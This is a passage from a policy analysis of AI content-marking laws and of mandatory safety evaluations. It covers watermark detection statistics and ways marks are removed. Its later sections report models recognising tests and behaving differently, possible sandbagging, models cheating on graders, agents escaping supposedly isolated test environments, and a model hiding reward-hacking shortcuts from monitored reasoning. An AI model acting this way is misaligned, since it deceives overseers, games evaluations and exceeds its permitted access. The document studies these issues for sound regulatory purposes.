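The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duty began. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, the code exempts free-form text under 200 tokens (about 150 words). It asks signatories to test their marks against deliberate removal and copying, and to offer a way of verifying them. It lists paraphrasing and translation among the everyday handling that a mark should survive.

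California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content that names the company and the system, and must give the public a free tool to detect it. From January 2027, large online platforms must also show users this kind of data and may not knowingly remove it.

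China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text. Providers must add a visible label, such as a notice at the start or end of the text, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. A visible notice is easy to add and for an inspector to check, but it disappears when somebody copies only the paragraphs they want.

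### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the simplest kind of watermark, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary in half at every step, then makes the tokens in one half a little more likely. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count how many tokens came from the favoured halves.

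People who write without the key use favoured words about half the time by chance. For a text of *n* words, the detector calculates

score = (favoured words − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

The top line is the number of favoured words above what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the amount by which the count normally varies in human writing. If 130 words in a 200-word text are favoured, the score is (130 − 100) ÷ √50, or 4.2. If someone rewrites the text and only 110 favoured words remain, the score falls to 1.4. An unedited 25-word text with the original proportion of favoured words has about 16 of them and also scores 1.4.

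The company then has to choose the score at which its detector reports a watermark. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (human writing flagged as watermarked) but misses more marked text. The table shows this trade-off for the simple watermark above, assuming that 65% of words are favoured on average before rewriting and 55% afterwards.

| Threshold | Human texts wrongly flagged | 200 marked words found | Same text found after rewriting | 25 marked words found |
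|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 32 in a million | 59% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 2.3 | About 1 in 100 | 98% | 18% | 17% |

The score grows only with the square root of the text's length. An unedited text needs about 180 words to score 4 on average, and the rewritten version would need 1,600.

Some kinds of writing carry little watermark signal at ordinary lengths. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Suppose the software multiplies the odds of favoured words by about seven. If the model is evenly split between two words and one is favoured, that word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. If one word has a 99% chance and only the alternatives are favoured, their combined chance rises from 1% to just 7%. Over many such near-certain choices, about 53% of words would be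 favoured, and a text would need roughly 3,500 words to reach a score of 4. Computer code, arithmetic and short factual answers consist largely of such choices. A stronger tilt would leave a clearer mark but would also cause the model to make errors.

Commercial watermarks are more refined. Claude's is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It uses the key and the last few words to generate the random number that settles each choice, so no group of words is more likely overall. OpenAI's method, textGrain, also leaves the average unchanged. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, gives an example from textGrain's lead author, Li Xiang. If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The designers limit how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark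 may use up. Both methods still depend on the model having choices to make, so short or predictable passages are a problem for them too.

Li also warned that settings tuned on English would need adjusting for Chinese. The same may be true of some of the EU's 24 official languages, and the published detection rates do not show how well the marks work in those languages.

### Images and signed metadata

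Images have far more room for a watermark than text does. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about three million colour values, and software can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing. A 200-word text has only about 270 tokens, and changing any of them changes the wording. An image generator can also add the watermark as it makes the picture, by putting a pattern in the random noise from which many image models start.

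Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file, describing how the file was made. Most large companies use an industry standard called C2PA. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI combines it with SynthID watermarks in its images. The signature lets anyone with a suitable tool confirm who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. A watermark usually reveals less, often only that a particular company's model was involved. But metadata is separate from the picture, so a converted copy or screenshot may not keep it.

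Metadata that marks content as AI-generated often disappears without anyone trying to hide it. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that social media platforms commonly strip metadata on upload to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying such metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. This was a single test, but it shows that viewers may not be told a video is artificial even when the provider has marked it. Article 50(2) does not require platforms to preserve marks, whereas California and China both regulate platforms directly.

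Plain text pasted into an email or a web form has no file to hold metadata, so metadata can't replace a text watermark there.

### Which companies now watermark text

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed OpenAI's text watermark as an unreleased research tool. Three of the largest developers now mark text, though under different conditions.

Anthropic applies watermarks the most widely. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. The company marks their text in its own products and, for nearly all of them, through its cloud partners. The marks apply worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit them to one region. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

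OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who build on its models through the API, which lets other software use them, can turn on the watermark for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

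The Decoder reports that Google has built SynthID into the Gemini app and website to watermark text. Google has also released the code so others can add it to their own models.

The difference between Anthropic's default and OpenAI's matters for enforcement. A small company in Lyon that sells a writing app built on Claude gets the watermark automatically. If it builds on OpenAI's models, it has to know about the duty and switch the feature on, assuming its model supports it. A regulator can check one developer's default much more easily than the settings of thousands of apps.

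Few people can check these text marks. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers, schools and some others. Ball argues that a provider can therefore comply fully while a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing. That criticism is stronger for text than for images, because OpenAI and Anthropic both offer public tools for checking image files.

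OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as a reason to keep text detectors private. A public detector would also let anyone trying to remove a watermark check whether they had succeeded.

### What the measurements show

OpenAI has published detection rates for its text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, with the false-positive rate set at 1%. OpenAI described the results for mathematics as "substantially lower". In a separate test on 400-token texts, the detection rate was 92% before editing, 66% after replacing 10% of the words with synonyms and 17% after replacing 25%.

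Suppose a university runs such a detector on 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 100 of them copied straight from ChatGPT. It would flag about 92 of the copied essays and about nine of the other 900, so about one in 11 flagged students would be innocent. If the 100 students had replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would flag only 17 of their essays, and about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. A stricter threshold would reduce the false accusations but catch even fewer of the edited essays.

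OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely, but that a full rewrite will.

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested a version of SynthID-Text with a second signal tied to the meaning of the text rather than to individual words. Across four kinds of alteration, its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed marks and false alarms, was 11.1% higher than SynthID-Text's. The improvement was especially large for paraphrased text, which suggests that watermarks based on word choice alone are particularly vulnerable to paraphrasing.

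*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two automatic detectors, which look for typical features of AI writing and need no key. The detectors did better on short texts, while the watermarks held up better when someone swapped individual words. A company that must mark a 100-word product description may therefore have no good option, because the detectors that work best at that length can wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated.

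The Commission paid for its own assessment of text marking, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), which examined five approaches: watermarks, metadata, automatic detection, logging and structural marking. In logging, the provider keeps a record of its output to compare with a suspect text. Puccetti recommends structural marking for models that anyone can download. No single approach met all the Act's requirements, although most came close to meeting individual ones.

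Puccetti also describes a conflict between two of the requirements, robustness and reliability. A robust watermark survives editing, so somebody could change a few words of a marked article to make it defamatory, and the mark would still point to the AI company. Puccetti counts resistance to this kind of forgery as part of reliability. Signed metadata resists forgery very well, because any change breaks the signature, but it is easy to remove. Using both helps but does not solve the problem, since someone can discard the metadata and then alter the watermarked text.

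*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared text watermarks with the Act's four criteria and also found none that met them all. Interoperability was the least developed criterion, with hardly any research on what it would mean for a watermark.

The main evidence on images predates the duty. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking and only four (8%) visibly labelled deepfakes. Image marking was a mature technology by then, so the low rate of marking mostly reflects what companies chose to do. The researchers note that providers often want to sell images without any sign of their origin. Outsiders also cannot verify some invisible marks. Meta, for example, said it used one but did not share its detection software.

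### Grading the EU's wording

The table applies the three questions about whether a rule is implementable to each part of Article 50(2).

| Wording | Can firms comply? | Can a regulator check? | Does it serve the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in a machine-readable format | Yes for services that companies run themselves; not reliably for downloadable models | Yes, with access to each company's detector | Partly, because people can't see the mark |
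| Detectable as artificial | Yes for images and long prose; often not for code or short answers | Only if someone sets a minimum length and a false-positive rate | Yes for unedited content |
| Effective | Mostly | Yes, with an agreed set of test samples | Yes for large amounts of ordinary AI text |
| Robust | Better for images than for text | Yes, once someone specifies which edits a mark must survive | Weak against people who want to hide the source |
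| Reliable | Yes for signed metadata; less so for text watermarks | Partly, since forgery is hard to test exhaustively | Yes, it protects people and companies from false attribution |
| Interoperable | Not by acting alone | Yes, an official can see whether one tool reads several companies' marks | Essential for anyone who doesn't know which AI wrote a text |
| As far as technically feasible | Yes, by definition | With difficulty, because companies hold most of the evidence | Mixed |

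Interoperability has the worst result because compliance depends on what other companies do. A fact-checker with a suspicious article would currently have to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately, and a negative answer from all three would not rule out a fourth company's model. Puccetti suggests a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would look for metadata and then send the text to each participating provider's detector, without any provider having to reveal its key. The legislature could have required providers to join such a service, and officials could easily have checked whether they had. Article 50(2) instead requires each company to be interoperable without specifying with whom.

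Whether the robustness requirement can be met depends heavily on how its details are written. Under the code of practice, marks should survive paraphrasing and translation, but OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that rewording or translating a text can make its mark undetectable. The Act's general requirement for robust marks allows for this limitation through its feasibility clause, but the code's more specific version sets a standard that the leading text methods don't yet meet.

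The exemption for standard editing is easier to comply with than it looks. Puccetti points out that the Act doesn't define an assistive purpose, but a text watermark partly settles the boundary because it marks only words that the model chose. If Claude corrects five commas in someone's essay, there is almost nothing to detect. If it translates the essay, it chooses every word, so the translation is watermarked even though the ideas are the author's. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of cheating, since the essay may be a legitimate translation.

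### Whether the duty came too early

Those who consider the duty premature argue that people will think the mark proves more than it does. Teachers and employers may treat a positive result as proof that a machine wrote the text and a negative one as proof that a person did, but neither conclusion follows. Organised disinformation campaigns can avoid the mark, so it will mainly appear on the writing of people who have no reason to avoid it. A text watermark that needs 200 tokens to be detected also misses short social media posts, where much disinformation appears.

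Some critics also argue that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words, but the evidence against this is fairly good. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports the view of Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code has a 200-token threshold. Anthropic cites a Google experiment that gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose, but a separate group who compared answers side by side saw no difference either.

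Supporters of the duty can accept an imperfect mark. A search engine can tolerate missing some machine-written pages, and so can a company that wants to keep AI text out of its training data. Most chatbot users never try to remove a mark. Marking text also takes little computing power compared with generating it, according to Puccetti.

The stronger argument is about competition between companies. OpenAI had working prototypes of a text watermark for about two years before August 2024 but did not release one. Willison (2024), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report about the company's internal documents, describes a survey in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. A duty on every provider in the same market removes much of the disadvantage of going first. About 190 organisations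 signed the code within weeks of its publication.

OpenAI introduced its watermark two months after the duty began, and Anthropic says it introduced its own to comply with the Act. This is good evidence that the law changed what companies did. It is weaker evidence that the law forced the development of new technology, because the basic method dates from 2022. textGrain, which OpenAI plans to release as open source, may be a small example of new technology, but Google and academic researchers were already improving text watermarks for their own reasons.

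The evidence supports a marking duty for images now, and for long text from services that companies run themselves. It does not support using a text mark as proof against an individual, which the Act neither requires nor forbids.

### What a trial before 2024 would have shown

Lawmakers added the marking duty late in the negotiations on the AI Act, so Open Loop's 2022 trial of the draft could not have covered it. A short trial in 2023 would have been possible, because OpenAI already had prototype watermarks and researchers had published simple ones.

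Three companies could each have generated a few thousand texts of 50, 200 and 800 words, including essays, code, factual answers and translations in several languages. Officials would have received them unlabelled and mixed with human writing, and used the companies' detectors to try to identify the watermarked ones. They could then have repeated the test after people had edited the texts in ordinary ways, without trying to hide anything. For images, they would have needed only to post a few pictures on the main social networks and download them again to see which marks remained.

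Some results, such as the failure on 25-word texts and on code, were predictable from the formula for the score, but a trial would have measured them while the rule's wording could still be changed. Officials would also have had to use three separate detectors, and would have seen that no company could make its mark interoperable alone. The loss of metadata would have led them to ask whether platforms should have a duty too.

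Lawmakers could then have written separate requirements for text and images, set a minimum length, and required providers to join a common verification service. They could also have set a maximum false-positive rate, because "effective" has no fixed meaning without one. The code set a minimum length in June 2026, after discussions with the providers who would have to meet it, but the code is voluntary, so a court doesn't have to accept the figure.

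The trial could not have predicted that Anthropic would mark text worldwide while OpenAI kept its watermark optional for developers, or how much methods would improve by 2026. The 2023 prototypes might have performed badly enough to persuade lawmakers to leave text out, as California did. OpenAI would then have had less reason to release a watermark that had been ready for years, and the public would know less about how well text watermarks work.

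## Mandatory safety evaluations against what AI models do

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. People use the results to predict how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tried, which is harder than checking a finished text for a watermark with the right detector. The EU, California and New York all rely on evaluations in their laws on the most advanced models.

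### Duties to test, publish and pass

A duty to test requires a developer to run evaluations, a duty to publish requires it to disclose what it did and found, and a duty to pass forbids it to release a model that does badly. A developer can meet the first two whatever the results, but the third requires a pass mark.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must also have testers try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission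 could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Under its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories should use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's drafters said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Under *Article 55*, a company that stays outside the code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

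According to Goodwin (2025), California's SB 53, a disclosure law, took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it set no numerical threshold for that risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch" by comparison. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. Other public disclosures include a model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

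New York came close to a stricter law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote the act, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version she signed in March 2026 as close to California's law in many respects. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office can add rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

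| Law | Must developers test? | Must they publish? | Must the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | Only against criteria the company sets itself |
| California, SB 53 | The law prescribes no particular test | Yes | No, but the company must follow its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, unless the new office adds detail | Yes | No |

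A company can always publish a document and an official can always check that it exists, so the middle column looks easy to implement. But SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own published framework, so a cautious legal department will promise as little as it can. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who accuses Anthropic of something like this. He says the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

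### What a clean test result proves

The 3/*n* limit on what Utah's acne pilot can reveal about rare errors also applies to AI evaluations. If a model's true rate of dangerous failures is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* realistic tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A popular AI model handles far more cases than a clinic, so even a low failure rate can mean many failures.

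| Clean runs | Highest likely failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a regulator that wants to be confident that the rate is below one failure in a million tasks needs about three million runs without a failure. A company might manage that for a chatbot's short answers, but the cost becomes prohibitive if each run is an agent working on a software project for several hours.

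A pass mark creates further problems. Suppose a law requires 3,000 test runs without a failure before release. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass about 5% of the time, as intended. A model ten times safer would still fail the test about 26% of the time. If the developer of the first model could make small changes and retake the test, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A rule would therefore have to limit retests, or count the failures from all of them.

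The runs also have to differ from one another. If the 3,000 runs are ten scenarios repeated 300 times each, the testers learn a lot about those ten situations but have a sample of only ten for estimating the share of all situations that would trigger a failure. The upper limit on that share is then 26%.

Most importantly, the formula only works if the model behaves the same way in use as in the test. This is a reasonable assumption for crash tests and drug trials, because cars and drugs can't detect that they are being tested.

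### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

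Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence in September 2025 that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks it isn't being tested.

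The effect on the 3/*n* rule can be severe. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, only the runs it doesn't recognise tell the testers anything. Graders also miss some failures. In simplified form:

highest likely failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × share of runs the model does not recognise × share of failures the graders catch)

If a model shows no failures in 3,000 runs but recognises 90% of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, assuming the graders catch every failure. If the graders also miss half the failures, the limit is 2%. To interpret the result, a regulator would need to know what share of runs the model recognises and what share of failures the graders miss. Neither is easy to measure. For example, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

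METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

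No evaluation before release can supply that last kind of evidence. METR's conclusion was sound partly because the model had already been released, so the same reasoning is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

Developers acknowledge that models may recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A dangerous model could look harmless if it hid its abilities. METR checked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and found that the model was probably not underperforming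 on purpose, although it had often cheated. Such a review depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could mislead.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A much wider search found no others of similar or worse severity. In August 2026 METR investigated an episode at OpenAI in which supposedly isolated agents got out of a test environment. The agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

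These incidents show that requiring safety tests also creates a risk. Evaluations of dangerous abilities often run without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, so a law that requires more of these evaluations also needs to require that they be isolated. Someone has to check the isolation, because the companies in both cases believed they had isolated their agents.

### Tests that wear out

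Legislators could avoid vague wording by naming a particular test, but a test can lose its value within a year or two. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, and developers used it for a time as a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research group, explains on its page about the benchmark that OpenAI withdrew its confidence in it in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could make scores too high, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could make scores too low.

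If a law passed in 2024 had set a threshold on this benchmark, companies would still have to report a number that a leading developer considers useless. The AI Act avoids this by requiring "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but standardising a test makes it harder to keep it state of the art. Standardisation takes time and usually means publishing the test, and models may then train on it.

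New tests are also getting harder to make. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best models' time horizon was about an hour. To measure long horizons, METR needs people to do long tasks first. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, or about 80 weeks of full-time work for one specialist.

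Long tasks are also harder to grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This weakens the hope that AI will soon supply the tests the law needs.

Measurement error matters most when a rule sets a threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method, but that the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical specialists, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A law might apply to models with a horizon above 16 hours,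 but a model measured at exactly 16 hours could really be at 7 or 37. At the current rate of progress, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of development, so the uncertainty might determine whether the law covered this year's model or next year's.

Benchmarks can also overstate what a model does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Some of the gap may come from how Naam made the estimates, by converting a general index of ability into task lengths, and real tasks are also messier than test tasks. The higher figure may still be more useful for a safety rule, because safety depends on what the model could do for somebody who tried hard.

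### How far testers agree

If a law requires a test, two competent testers should reach similar results. Otherwise, a company can choose the more lenient one. Government AI institutes have worked together to check whether their test results agree.

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes both evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and they got different results when comparing it with other models. The US institute gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. The UK institute's tests included private tasks. The model solved 36% of the tasks that the institute called apprentice level, compared with 29% for the best of the other models.

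The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The US difference is a single challenge out of 40 (13 solved instead of 14), and the margin of error on a score of 32.5% is about 15 percentage points either way. The institutes also used different tasks. But a rule banning the release of any model better at hacking than existing ones could have led to opposite decisions in London and Washington.

An international network of institutes has since run joint exercises to find out where such differences come from. In a November 2024 pilot, the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. In the next exercise, published in 2025, Singapore led participants from nine jurisdictions in testing two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated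 more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards.

Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, so a developer that tested only in English would have overestimated its model's safety for many users. Human reviewers and AI models used as judges also sometimes reached different verdicts on the same answer. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer guidelines for human reviewers and more testing of the instructions given to AI judges.

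A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems with the testing methods because they considered agent testing too new for the scores to matter much. This is relevant to lawmakers because the officials who would carry out mandatory evaluations of agents were still working out how to run them.

The institutes shared their tasks and discussed their settings. A developer and a regulator would have less reason to cooperate so closely under a law, so a mandatory evaluation would need to specify details that sound trivial, such as how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and who grades it.

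### A plausible rule that would have hidden the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Suppose a regulator wanted models to stop taking shortcuts, such as writing code that satisfies an automatic grader without doing the job. An obvious rule would require developers to penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Every developer could comply at little expense, and an official could check by searching the reasoning for suspicious phrases.

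In one small training run that was not part of any product, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The model used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

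If those signs track real shortcuts, a run that started with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silent, would have ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. The inspector searching for phrases would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

This was one small run, and Google had to infer shortcuts from features of the solutions. But a single clear counterexample is enough to reject a rule that assumes the opposite. A company could comply with the rule and a regulator could check that it had, yet the rule would make the models worse and the evidence about them less reliable.

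Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator might prefer to ban such penalties. This would probably be better, but Google applied its penalty by accident, so a developer could break the ban without knowing it. A regulator would need access to training records to find out.

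Even without a penalty, written reasoning is an incomplete guide. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025), researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. These contradictions appeared in up to 13% of cases for production models and in 0.04% for the best of the reasoning models.

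Cheng adds the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet, so developers required to run state-of-the-art tests would not have found it.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

One answer to weak tests is to let independent experts judge all the evidence together. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, under terms that neither the EU code nor California's law required.

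In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their low-risk conclusion will become outdated as models improve, which makes it an awkward basis for a certificate.

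The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to veto or redact their text, but it made no redactions to this review.

It is also difficult to check how far AI speeds up AI research, even against a threshold that a company has written itself. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the highest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where automation is a plausible cause. In its October 2026 securities filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read METR's evidence as showing that the company had crossed it.

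All three were applying the same two sentences, which are hard to apply partly because nobody has a unit for "progress" and partly because much of the evidence is ambiguous. The public can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, since competitors would want details of how a company automates its research. A duty to publish would face the same problem, so a confidential report to a regulator is a more realistic way to get such evidence.

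Reviewers do at least challenge developers' claims. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February version of the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Publishing that version was still enough for Anthropic to comply with a duty to publish.

Evaluators' access has since improved. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees' (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Both are promises, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose a different evaluator the next year.

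### Should the mandates wait for better methods?

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a strong argument for developing the methods first. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Companies also seldom make structured claims that someone could verify or refute, so Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

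A premature mandate can do harm as well as waste money. A model that passes an official evaluation looks safe to customers and legislators, even if it passed only because it detected the test. Companies would also have a reason to train models to pass, which would make the evaluation unreliable for everyone else. Once a law specifies a method, the people who sell it will defend it.

Supporters of mandates reply that nobody develops a method unless someone is required to use it. Some evidence supports this. In August 2025, a month after the EU published its code, METR (2025) released a template that companies can use to write a safety framework based on the code. The template sets standards for evaluations, including qualified teams, adequate resources and rigorous procedures. Before the code, a company could leave all of these undefined.

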